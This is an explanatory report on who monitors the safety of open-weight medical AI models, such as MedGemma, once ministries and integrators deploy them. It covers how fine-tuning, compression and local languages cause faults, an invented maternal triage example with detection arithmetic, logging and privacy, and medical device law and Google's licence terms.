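# Who monitors safety after open weights enter a foreign public health system

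## How a foreign developer's open weights reach a public health service

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Any computer with enough memory to hold the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the file so that people can copy, run and alter the model on their own machines, and these models are said to have open weights.

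Public health services have started to build tools on such models, often with weights from a company in another country. These tools are attractive because they can work in a clinic with no internet connection, and patient records can stay where they are. But a maker of medicines or medical devices normally has to watch for harm from its product, correct faults and recall bad batches. A company that has published model weights may do none of this for a clinic it doesn't know about. Who should do it instead depends a good deal on how the weights reached the clinic.

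### From a published file to a clinical tool

A language model can generate text without a connection to its developer. The computer converts the input text into numbers and multiplies them by the model's tables of weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word fragment. Software then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model rarely suits a clinic without changes, so someone usually fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples from the task it will do. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that takes little computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model replaces it with W + BA, where B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1%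 of the roughly 16.8 million in W.

The correction is therefore a small file that anyone can publish separately. *cds-maternal-4b*, which Japhari published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is one example. It adapts MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, to turn free-text accounts of maternal health cases into structured fields for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A user loads Google's weights and then applies Japhari's correction, so the tool combines the work of two developers who need not have been in contact.

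Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. If those 16 values lie 0.05 apart, weights of 0.13 and 0.17 both become 0.15. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size but makes nearly every weight slightly wrong. These errors usually do little damage to the output, but they may affect some languages or medical topics more than others. A fine-tuned or compressed model is called a derivative model, and staff in a clinic with modest hardware are probably using one.

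With a hosted model, by contrast, the weights stay on the developer's servers. A clinic sends its text over the internet, the servers run the model, and the answer comes back. The developer can keep records of failures and replace a faulty version for every customer on the same afternoon.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compare hosted and open models for health services in *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity*. Hosted models carry recurring fees, while open ones cost little to license but a lot to set up. They rate the quality of hosted models as consistent but generic and that of open models as variable but adaptable. They firmly favour open models, mainly for privacy and for access in poorer regions. That seems right on those grounds, but variable quality makes safety harder to monitor. A fault in one hospital's version may be absent from another's, so a clean record at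 one hospital is weak evidence that the model is safe elsewhere.

Many models marketed as "open" come without their training data or the methods behind them, according to the announcement of MeditronFO by EPFL, the Swiss technology institute in Lausanne. A ministry that has only the weights can test what a model does, but it has little chance of tracing a fault to the data that caused it. MeditronFO makes medical versions of language models and publishes the data, code and evaluation methods along with the weights. The EPFL team is preparing clinical trials at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania to find out whether doctors follow or reject the models' recommendations and what then happens to patients.

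### The parties in the chain

Malaysia's AskCPG, which answers clinicians' questions from the country's clinical practice guidelines, illustrates most of the chain. According to Google's *Elevating national guideline inquiries with MedGemma's multimodal reasoning*, a local firm, Qmed Asia, developed it with the Malaysian Health Technology Assessment Section. To extend it to medical images, the firm had OpenAI's GPT-5 caption a sample of 1,676 chest X-rays, eye images and skin photographs, then fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter MedGemma on the captioned images. MedGemma now turns an image into a structured caption, and the older text system combines the caption with the guidelines to produce an answer.

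| Party | Role | In AskCPG |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained and released the base model | Google |
| Integrator | Turns the weights into a working health tool | Qmed Asia |
| Health authority | Runs the tool in its services | Ministry of Health, through its assessment section |
| Regulator | Authorises and polices medicines or devices | Google's account mentions none |
| Funder | Pays for the deployment | Google's account mentions none |
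| Clinician | Uses the output in caring for someone | Over a thousand professionals a month |
| Patient | Bears the harm if the output is wrong | The person in the image |

The table simplifies the case. OpenAI released no weights here, but GPT-5's captions influenced what the Malaysian derivative learned, so a mistake in a caption it produces today could originate with either of two American companies or with the firm that combined their work. The model runs on Qmed Asia's own infrastructure, so the integrator is also the day-to-day operator.

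Qmed Asia ran a fine-tuned copy of a model instead of using a hosted service. According to Google, hosted services came with high recurring costs, complicated privacy governance and mutual agreements with the provider, and running the copy cut the cost of each answer by over 60%. It also removed the agreement with the provider, which is the obvious place for a clause on who passes safety information to whom.

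### What people mean by a donated model

People use the word "donation" for arrangements that leave the developer with very different obligations.

The most common route is public release. The developer posts the weights on a website under a licence, and anyone can download them. MedGemma reaches most of its users this way. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) describes the models as free for research and commercial use and as a starting point that other developers must validate and adapt. The developer has no particular recipient in mind and owes each one only what the licence and the general law require.

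Sometimes a developer or its charitable arm adds money or engineers. Jacaranda Health, a maternal health organisation that works in several African countries, received a $1.4 million grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropy, for its work on generative AI. The Standard's *Jacaranda to roll out AI-driven initiatives to improve healthcare systems* reports that a fellowship followed, and that the collaboration improved the accuracy of Jacaranda's Swahili language model. In such cases the developer or its charitable arm knows who is using the technology and for what, and may learn of failures during the collaboration. But a development grant does not necessarily require anyone to tell them about a failure a year later.

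A formal gift of a model to a named government would normally produce a written agreement between the developer and that government. The agreement could specify who receives incident reports, how long the developer will supply fixes, and the conditions for withdrawing a version. The sources for the deployments described below describe agencies and firms that put published models to use, and none presents a deployment as a formal gift.

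### Where governments already use open weights

India's National Health Authority, the largest public body in this group, launched Aarogya Setu 2.0 on 29 June 2026. The app dates from the COVID-19 pandemic, and the new version gathers personal health records and government health services in one place. Google's *Bringing AI to India's digital health infrastructure* (2026) describes how the app uses Gemma 4, the company's general-purpose open model. Gemma 4 works with a Google toolkit to identify a health record's type and extract details such as the names, methods and results of laboratory tests from text or images. The toolkit then applies fixed rules to put these details into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. The Government of Goa's *APPEALS TO AVAIL BENEFIT OF AAROGYA SETU 2.0* (2026) presents the app to citizens as a way for individuals and families to manage their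 health information.

So Gemma 4 gives no medical advice in this app, but it could still do harm. If it misread a laboratory value, the error would enter the patient's record in a standard format and be passed on to the next hospital. Google does not say where the model runs, who would correct such an error, or on what terms the authority uses the software.

Taiwan's use is less directly involved in patient care. Golden and Mahvar write that its National Health Insurance Administration applied MedGemma to more than 30,000 pathology reports to extract data on patients' condition before lung cancer surgery. The data was meant to inform policy, so an extraction error would distort a statistic but cause no immediately visible harm to a patient.

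Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda* describes EaseHealth, an app from Crane AI Labs that runs a fine-tuned, compressed version of MedGemma offline on health workers' phones in Uganda. The app covers maternal and child health, malaria, pneumonia and tuberculosis. It lists warning signs and suggested checks, and deliberately leaves out drug doses. Crane AI Labs tested it over five days in 15 health facilities in Luweero District, where 268 health workers agreed to take part and the app recorded at least 87 assessments. During one complicated delivery, it flagged eclampsia, a dangerous seizure disorder of pregnancy, as a risk. The midwife ran the checks, ruled it out and made her own decision. Her response to this false alarm is reassuring, but 87 assessments can reveal very little about whether the app misses real dangers.

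That error matters most when a tool decides which patients reach a human. Jacaranda's text-message service for mothers, PROMPTS, runs with governments and other partners in Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania and Nigeria. Its entry on MIT Solve, a programme that backs social ventures, describes a Gemma-based model that answers common questions automatically and sends higher-risk ones to trained nurses, so a serious message misclassified as routine gets an automatic reply.

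### MedGemma 2

Google's latest release will probably bring more such tools. Mohta and Golden (2026) announced it on 3 December 2026, in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, for clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. Taiwan's Liberty Times describes the two versions in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (自由時報, 2026). The larger one, with about 26 billion parameters, needs some 58 gigabytes of memory and a data-centre graphics processor. The smaller one, E4B, needs about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits, or 4 to 5 when compressed to a mixture of 4 and 8 bits, which is small enough for a good phone. Both can now call outside tools, so a developer can, for example, have them fetch a patient's test results from a hospital's records system before answering.

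On MedAgentBench, a set of multi-step tasks with patient records, Google reports a success rate of 86.3% for the large model and 53.3% for the small one. A clinic relying on a phone therefore gets a model that fails nearly half of these tasks, compared with about one in seven for a hospital with a server room. Faisal (2026) notes in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed offline build, so the success rate on a phone may be even lower.

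Because of hardware limits, some users will run versions of the model even less like those Google has measured. 自由時報 gives the recommended device memory as 12 gigabytes or more. The phones in the Ugandan test had 8 gigabytes, and Google reports that most health workers' phones there could not run even the earlier model. Crane AI Labs is therefore looking at heavier compression to fit devices with 4 gigabytes.

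Google says MedGemma 2 is a base for developers. It says health institutions must fine-tune the model, validate it and assess its safety for their own purpose, and that nobody should use its output directly for diagnosis, treatment or decisions about care. The MedGemma family has more than 10 million downloads, 60,000 users and 1,000 derivative models. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, one of India's leading public hospitals, is developing and evaluating tools for outpatient triage and skin screening with MedGemma and other open Google models.

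### The money behind deployment

Running free weights still requires servers, phones, fine-tuning and staff, and in poorer countries a funder often pays for these. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, so only part of the money goes to health. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, expected the sum to grow, but said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. A ministry that has just lost aid money is poorly placed to hire a team to monitor its models.

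Some of the foundation's other commitments involve companies best known for hosted models. Its $50 million partnership with OpenAI is to start in Rwanda and reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028 (Fortune, 2026). A programme with Anthropic, worth $200 million over four years, covers health, education and economic mobility. About half of that value consists of usage credits for Anthropic's model Claude and access to the company's technical staff, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic joins Gates Foundation on $200m health AI pledge*. Unlike downloaded weights, usage credits can run out, but Anthropic operates the model for as long as they last.

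### An invented example: the triage assistant

Suppose a ministry of health runs a maternal triage assistant in 400 clinics. The assistant is a compressed, fine-tuned version of a model whose weights a foreign developer donated. In one local language, it sometimes understates danger signs. For example, when a woman late in pregnancy describes a severe headache and blurred vision, it may rate her case as routine.

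| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Clinics | 400 |
| Consultations per clinic per day | 25 |
| Consultations per day, all clinics | 10,000 |
| Clinics that use the affected language | 80 |
| Consultations per day in that language | 2,000 |
| Rate of understated danger signs in that language | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected understated danger signs per day | 1 |

If the fault occurs once a day across the 80 clinics, it occurs about 250 times in a working year of 250 days. Each clinic meets it about once in 80 working days, or roughly three times a year. Often the midwife notices that the rating makes no sense and refers the woman anyway, which makes the event a near miss. If she trusts the rating and the mother or baby comes to harm, it is an incident.

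Testing before launch would probably not have caught this. A trial of 87 consultations, the number of assessments reported from Luweero, would have had about a 4% chance of containing at least one such error, even if every consultation had been in the affected language. For a 95% chance, the ministry would have needed about 6,000 consultations in that language, with a clinician checking each one.

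The midwife sees the same wrong rating whatever caused it. The fault could have come from the developer's training data, which may have included little text in the language, from the integrator's fine-tuning examples, or from rounding the weights to fit a cheap phone.

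## What each party can see once the weights are copied

Anyone who wants to know why the triage assistant rated a woman in danger as routine, and whether it will do so again, needs access to four things. The first is what the midwife typed and what the tool answered. The second is the exact version in use, which covers the weights, any fine-tuning or compression, and the prompt (the standing instructions that the integrator adds to each question). The third is the patient's outcome, because a routine rating is an error only if the woman was in fact ill. The fourth is information about failures at other sites, because one odd rating could be a typing mistake, but the same rating in a dozen clinics suggests a fault in the tool. A party's visibility, meaning its access to these four things, depends mostly on where the model runs.

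| | Hosted model | Government server | Offline phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Developer, unless its contract forbids keeping them; health authority, if it saves its own copy | Health authority, or the integrator that runs the server for it | The phone alone, until someone copies its log |
| Exact version | Developer; the clinic may see only a product name | Whoever runs the server | The phone; the integrator knows only what it last sent out |
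| Patient's outcome | Clinic or hospital | Clinic or hospital; the health authority may be able to link it to the logs | Clinic or hospital, often on paper |
| Failures at other sites | Developer, as far as its logs reveal them | Health authority, within its own country | Nobody, until staff report them |

The outcome row barely changes from left to right. A developer that hosts the model can store the description of a headache and the word "routine", but its record stops when the exchange ends. If the woman has a seizure two days later, the hospital records it in its maternity register. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work after launch in a similar way. Developers track the system's stability and any drift in its performance, while the organisations that adopt the tool check whether it is safe in their workflow. The paper treats tracking health outcomes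 as a long-term aim, which records held in separate organisations may hinder.

A developer that releases its weights loses the logs, the version history and the comparison between customers. It never had data on patient outcomes, even when it hosted the model. Monitoring can be better on a government server than under the developer's hosting, because the health authority could link the tool's logs to hospital records that no foreign company would get. Monitoring is hardest when the model runs on an offline phone, because nobody outside the clinic sees any data unless someone makes an effort to collect it.

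Even a party with access to the logs will miss many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitors will probably do worse with a misjudged headache, because the wrong answer looks like any other in a log. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that some vendors of clinical AI don't monitor local performance at all, and that those that do get an incomplete picture.

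### How failures arise after release

Some faults are in the tool before it reaches a clinic. Fine-tuning, for instance, can undo the developer's safety training, so the base model's safety record is a poor guide to the safety of what an integrator has built on it. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions, on subjects such as poisoning and overdose, and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions unsafely. UltraMedical, a medical derivative of that model, answered 61.2% unsafely, while another medical derivative answered only 4.8% unsafely.

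A safety test of the derivative may not settle the matter either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no overall safety gain from medical fine-tuning, and only UltraMedical improved consistently. Both experiments mainly measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so a ministry would have to test separately for whether it understates danger signs.

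Compression has a smaller and less predictable effect. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, ran five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits. On multiple-choice medical questions, no model lost more than 1.9% of its score at 8 bits. At 4 bits, BioMistral-7B lost 19.7% of its score on Indian medical entrance questions, the largest fall on any multiple-choice test. But its score fell from 21.3% to 17.1%, and random guessing among four options would average 25%, so this is weak evidence of lost knowledge. Med42-8B's fall from 61.0% to 56.9% on US licensing questions is stronger evidence.

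Losses on open-ended questions could be larger. Llama-3.1-8B lost 23% at 4 bits, though each model graded its own answers and compression may have changed the grading. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3% overall but 26.8% on emergencies, a subgroup of 19 cases. On this evidence, 8-bit compression looks like a reasonable default. At 4 bits, which MedGemma 2's phone build uses for part of its weights, someone has to test the particular file. *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026) adds that a compressed medical model may keep its answer but change the reasons it gives. A midwife may well rely on those reasons when deciding whether to believe a rating.

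The largest losses come from local languages. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 12 English questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis with one in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. It tested five compressed models small enough to run locally and one large hosted model. Two Hausa speakers scored all 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for an actively harmful one.

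| Models | Mean score in English | Mean score in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five local models, 4 to 9 billion parameters | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One large hosted model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The experiment was small, and the raters agreed poorly on which answers were harmful. On the first count, 38% of the local models' Hausa answers were harmful, but this fell to 25% after the team settled the disagreements, so both figures are rough. The gap in correctness is more reliable because the second rater, scoring blind, also found it. A health worker would notice at once that the four-billion-parameter MedGemma returned nothing for most Hausa questions, but she might not notice the harmful answers that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 gave more often.

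Performance doesn't drop this much in every language. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it covered did better in English than in African languages on average, but Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Dialect may also matter. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), Llama 3.1 diagnosed 80% of cases correctly in standard English, 65% in Nigerian Pidgin and 60% in Yoruba-inflected English. The test had only 20 cases, so each one changes the result by five percentage points.

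An integrator can also cause faults without changing the weights, by rewording the prompt. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma on 4,183 medical exam questions and 1,000 questions about research abstracts. Shuffling the answer options changed its choice 59.1% of the time and cut accuracy by up to 27.4 percentage points. On an X-ray question in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026), reversing the order of "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" raised MedGemma's score from 56% to 75%. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a small model that answered one question correctly under three wordings and wrongly under two. A triage tool that chooses between "urgent" and "routine" may have the same weakness. A programmer could swap the two words without thinking of it as a change to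 the model, so a version record that omits the prompt is incomplete.

Medical guidelines also change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 guideline revisions and gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the new text. GPT-5 graded whether each answer recognised the change and whether it fully applied it. The four-billion-parameter MedGemma recognised 88.9% of the changes and fully applied 53.8%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% and fully applied 77.9%. An incomplete answer can still be safe, but two clinicians who checked 300 answers from another small model judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect. A tool like Malaysia's AskCPG, which supplies the guideline text with each question, therefore can't rely on the model to follow all of it.

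Finally, the patients may differ from those in the training data. The evidence, which comes from image classifiers and statistical models, is mixed, so a ministry can't tell in advance how well a model will work on its own patients. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), the share of a model's alarms that were right fell from 43.8% to 22.3% in a new population. Part of the reason was that diabetes was rarer there, which makes a larger share of alarms false even if the model works as well as before. In *SAGE* (2026), models trained on European endoscopy images lost 0.67 to 0.75 on South Asian images on the F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers had to map one dataset's categories onto another's, which may explain some of the drop. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence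 Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), however, models trained only on Scandinavian data graded Iraqi patients' samples about as accurately as experienced pathologists.

### How long a rare fault stays hidden

The triage fault occurs about once a working day across the 80 affected clinics, or about once every 80 working days at each clinic. Staff may report only a small share of these faults, as happens with problems caused by medicines. If they report 5%, the ministry receives about one report every 20 working days. A single clinic files one about every 1,600 working days, which is more than six years at 250 working days a year.

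The ministry collects three reports in 60 working days, and by then the fault has occurred about 60 times. The chance that any two of the three reports came from the same clinic is about 4%, so each looks like an isolated case to the staff who filed it. Someone who reads all three could connect them if each report gives the language and the version.

The reported 5% will also tend to be near misses, because a midwife who trusts a wrong rating won't know there is anything to report until the woman comes back ill.

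The ministry could test for the fault instead of waiting for reports. Let p be the probability that one test case exposes it. The probability that n independent cases all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For random consultations in the affected language, p is 1/2,000 and n is about 6,000, as calculated earlier. For cases written to contain a danger sign, p might be 1/20, which would make n 59.

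How often a fault appears depends on which cases are checked. If 1 consultation in 100 involves a danger sign and the tool understates 1 danger sign in 20, it goes wrong in 1 consultation in 2,000. A clinician who writes only danger-sign cases would see the fault in 1 case in 20, because this leaves out the 99% of consultations where it can't occur. At five minutes a case, checking the random consultations would take 500 hours, and checking the danger-sign cases would take about five.

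The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but test cases often are not. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a set of 17,942 Kinyarwanda triage rows that contthe same nine phrases in different sentence frames. If a fault depends on the phrase, the set provides little more evidence than nine cases would. A targeted test also finds only the kind of failure its author thought of. Even 59 clean results show only that the tool probably understates fewer than 5% of danger signs. With 20 danger signs a day in that language, a 1% rate would still mean 50 understated cases a year.

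High failure rates are much easier to detect. If a quarter of the answers in a language are harmful, as Gabriel and colleagues estimated for Hausa, asking 11 independent questions gives a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A ministry could run this test in an afternoon before signing anything.

### Watching the tool without exporting records

Most local monitoring starts with a log. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a format for recording each use of a medical AI tool in nine fields, including version, input, output, outcome and user feedback. A health system can run MedLog without the vendor's help. It can also log only a sample of uses, or hold records locally before writing them to the main store, which would suit clinics with poor connections.

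In the intensive care unit of Bern's university hospital, this log exposed a fault in a warning model that nobody at the bedside could have seen. Among patients who were about to deteriorate, the model's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last laboratory test went from under 2 hours old to over 22. A doctor would probably take a falling score as good news. Its developers had checked for this effect before launch and found it minor, but their analysis left out periods with missing measurements. A second pilot, in Ho Chi Minh City, covered only 15 tetanus patients but showed that a hospital with fewer resources can keep such a log. Clinicians there annotated 1,105 of its 3,406 records. In the log, alerts stayed high while patients were recovering.

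If a death leads to a dispute, whoever runs the server may be tempted to edit the log. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that stays inside the health institution and stores in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that if an entry is edited later, the fingerprints no longer match. The log is a proof of concept that nobody has used in live care, and the paper acknowledges that a privileged user could still remove entries from the end.

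The ministry could keep the 59 danger-sign cases as a fixed test set, which needs no patient records, and rerun them whenever the integrator changes the weights, the compression or the prompt. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) note in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that such sets catch the return of known failures but not the effects of a new mix of patients, so they also have clinicians review fresh random samples.

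For real cases, the hard part is finding out the right answer. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes an automated system that rechecks medical image models and retrains those whose performance drops. On chest X-rays split by date, the system found that one model's recall (the share of true cases it identified) had fallen by 40.6% for one of its two categories. But the system needs correct labels, which are often missing or late in real clinics. Only one of the paper's five datasets had a real split by date, so there is little evidence yet on how well the system detects decline over time.

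Clinicians who review samples can supply those labels, but a simple agreement score would hide the triage fault. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A checker that misses all five and raises five false alarms still agrees with clinicians on 90. Similarly, the triage assistant could agree with clinicians on 99.95% of consultations in the affected language and still have the fault. In a mammography study cited in the same paper, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy, so reviewers should also judge each case before they see the tool's rating.

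Random review is also slow. At 100 consultations a month in the affected language, clinicians would need five years to review 6,000. They would do better to spend most of their time on cases the tool rated routine despite a mention of headache, bleeding or blurred vision, and the rest on randomly chosen cases, to find problems nobody has thought of. Handing the review to another AI model is risky. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a paediatric tool in which AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

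Summary counts could find this fault fastest. Suppose each clinic sends the ministry a count, by language and version, of women who reached hospital as emergencies within two days of the tool rating them routine. Without the fault, say this happens after 1 consultation in 1,000, or to 40 women in 20 working days in the affected language. If every woman whose danger sign the tool understated also ends up in hospital, the count rises to 60. That is about three standard deviations above normal, so the ministry would have a clear signal (a pattern that calls for investigation) in the time it takes to receive one voluntary report. If only half of these women reach hospital, it would need about four months. At a single clinic, the expected count would rise only from 0.5 to 0.75, too small a change to notice. But clinics and hospitals would have to link their records to produce the count, and where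 those records are on paper, this may be the hardest of these methods to set up.

### Privacy and sovereignty

Even a log that never leaves the clinic records what women told a midwife, and often who the midwife was. Patients may hold back if they think the government is reading, and staff may stop recording mistakes if managers use the log to judge them. These are good reasons to limit access, keep full text only for a sample of cases, and delete it on a schedule. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to the clinical data instead of the data itself.

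Sending logs abroad meets a stronger objection, which Kenyans have raised in court against a health funding and data-sharing deal with the United States. The Consumer Federation of Kenya said that Kenyan courts and regulators would have no power to recall the data, restrict it or oversee its use once it was abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). The American envoy answered that the patient data is anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). In October 2026 the Court of Appeal let the deal go ahead temporarily because suspending it could disrupt treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. The High Court then struck the deal down on 8 December.

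According to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), the High Court based its ruling on the process behind the agreements, which it found breached Article 10 of the constitution, which sets out national values such as public participation. So the ruling doesn't forbid a ministry to share safety data with a foreign developer, but it suggests that a ministry takes a legal risk if it arranges this quietly.

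Anonymising free text offers weak protection. Sidhu and colleagues warn that others could re-identify people in logs even after an organisation has removed or aggregated the sensitive details. A note about a 17-year-old with twins who had a seizure in a village of 300 people identifies her without a name. Counts are safer, but a count of one from a small clinic can also identify someone, so the ministry would need to combine counts from small sites before sharing anything.

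The developer seldom needs the patient's record. To investigate the triage fault, it needs the exact version of the model and a case that reproduces the error, which a clinician can create by inventing a woman with the same symptoms and describing her in the same words. For patterns across countries, Noori and colleagues point to federated methods, in which each site runs the calculation on its own data and shares only the result.

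Sovereignty also gives a ministry a reason to monitor. Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation defines it for health ministries as the ability to choose, to leave and to judge. In *You cannot download a data centre* (2026), he argues that developing countries can still gain control over models, but mostly not over hardware. A ministry that runs downloaded weights has chosen a model and can leave it, but can't judge the model unless it keeps a log or runs tests. A hosted model wouldn't avoid the privacy problem either, since every consultation would go to the developer's servers, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

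## Who counts as the manufacturer

When reports of the triage fault reach the ministry, someone has to investigate them, correct the tool and warn the other clinics. Medical device law gives these jobs to the manufacturer, the party responsible for the finished device regardless of who made its parts.

A hospital infusion pump, for example, may contain a battery, motor and software from three different firms. If the pump gives a patient too much of a drug, each firm can blame the other two. The law therefore makes the company that sells the pump responsible for all of it. That company has to test the parts together, collect reports of harm and recall the pumps if necessary. It may later recover its costs from the battery firm under their contract, but the regulator can deal with one company from the start.

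This works partly because the pump company can choose its suppliers and make them sign a contract. An integrator that downloads model weights gets whatever terms the developer has posted, and usually can't negotiate them.

### Intended purpose and the name on the product

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no legal force in a Ugandan clinic, but it is a useful example because its definitions are detailed and Brazil and others have borrowed from it.

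Under the regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Regulators work out the intended purpose from the label, the instructions, the clinical evaluation and the advertising. General-purpose software doesn't become a device just because a hospital uses it.

The triage assistant shows a midwife how urgently a woman needs care, so it is almost certainly a device. Software that only stores or transfers records usually isn't. By that test, India's Aarogya Setu, which uses Gemma 4 to extract laboratory values from documents, might well fall outside device law, and Taiwan's extraction of cancer data for policy almost certainly would. A tool outside device law has no legal manufacturer, so nobody has a manufacturer's duties, even though a misread laboratory value can hurt a patient.

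The manufacturer of a device is the person or organisation that makes it, or has it made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A health ministry that puts its crest on the start screen can therefore be the manufacturer even if it wrote none of the code. The regulation also covers devices supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. A firm also takes on the manufacturer's obligations if it sells an existing device under its own name, changes the device's purpose, or alters it enough to affect its compliance.

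A general model like Gemma 4 has no medical purpose until someone gives it one. MedGemma is harder to classify, because Google presents it as a starting point that others must validate but also lists medical image interpretation among its common uses. Mohta and Golden also offer the new version for building clinical tools. These statements matter because advertising counts towards intended purpose. Google is probably still a supplier of parts rather than the manufacturer, because it addresses developers and tells them not to use the output directly in care. A page recommending MedGemma to midwives would weaken that position.

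### The model as a component

Device makers have long built on software they did not write, such as operating systems and databases. The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, calls it "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP). The term covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records.

The standard puts all the work on the device's manufacturer. Depending on how dangerous a failure could be, the manufacturer has to:

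- record the component's name, maker and exact version
- specify what the component must do and what hardware and software it needs
- check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could endanger a patient
- plan how to deal with the supplier's updates and the end of its support

The supplier has no duties under the standard and may never learn that its product is inside a medical device.

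An integrator would probably treat downloaded weights as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), but they don't fit that category well. A database supplier can publish a numbered list of known bugs, whereas a model's developer can publish test scores and general limitations but can't list the triage fault if it has never tested the model in that language.

Specifying what the component must do is also harder for a triage model than for a database, which must return the record the user asked for. The requirement for a triage model has to be statistical, for example that it understates fewer than 1% of danger signs in each language. By the formula used earlier for test cases, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent danger-sign cases per language, with none understated.

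An integrator that counts as the manufacturer may also lack the means to repair the model. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, expect manufacturers to retrain models as patients and equipment change. But they acknowledge that retraining a large base model from scratch may take too much computing power, and that a manufacturer may no longer have all the data. They also cite a finding that only 2% of AI devices cleared in the United States reported an update with new data, which suggests that even companies that accept the role of manufacturer rarely update their models.

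### Google's terms for medical models

MedGemma 2 is built on Gemma 4, but the two have different licences. Google announced Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (*Gemma 4*, 2026). Faisal reports that MedGemma 2 comes under Google's own terms for health models and a separate policy on prohibited uses. Users must accept the terms before downloading it from Hugging Face.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) forbid any use that could lead a health regulator to deem Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device. The word "could" makes the ban so wide that a user might break it without doing anything unsafe, simply because a regulator somewhere defines "manufacturer" broadly.

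The terms also require anyone who copies or distributes the models to "seek" authorisation from the health regulator "when applicable". This clause requires only an application, and only where local law does. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* overstates it as a rule that diagnosis or treatment with the weights requires approval as a medical device. Another clause forbids illegal uses, but neither clause adds a safety check in a country that doesn't regulate medical software.

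Google supplies the models "as is", without any warranty, and the user takes on all the risks of using them. The user must also indemnify Google, paying its legal costs and any damages, if a third party makes a claim over an injury resulting from that use. The indemnity also covers proceedings by regulators, and the terms set no limit on the amount.

If the mother in the triage example sued Google, the ministry might have to pay for Google's defence against one of its own citizens. Any dispute between the ministry and Google would go to a court in Santa Clara County, California. The indemnity doesn't apply where the law prohibits it. Many governments restrict such open-ended financial promises, so a ministry's lawyers should check whether the official who clicked "accept" had the power to make one.

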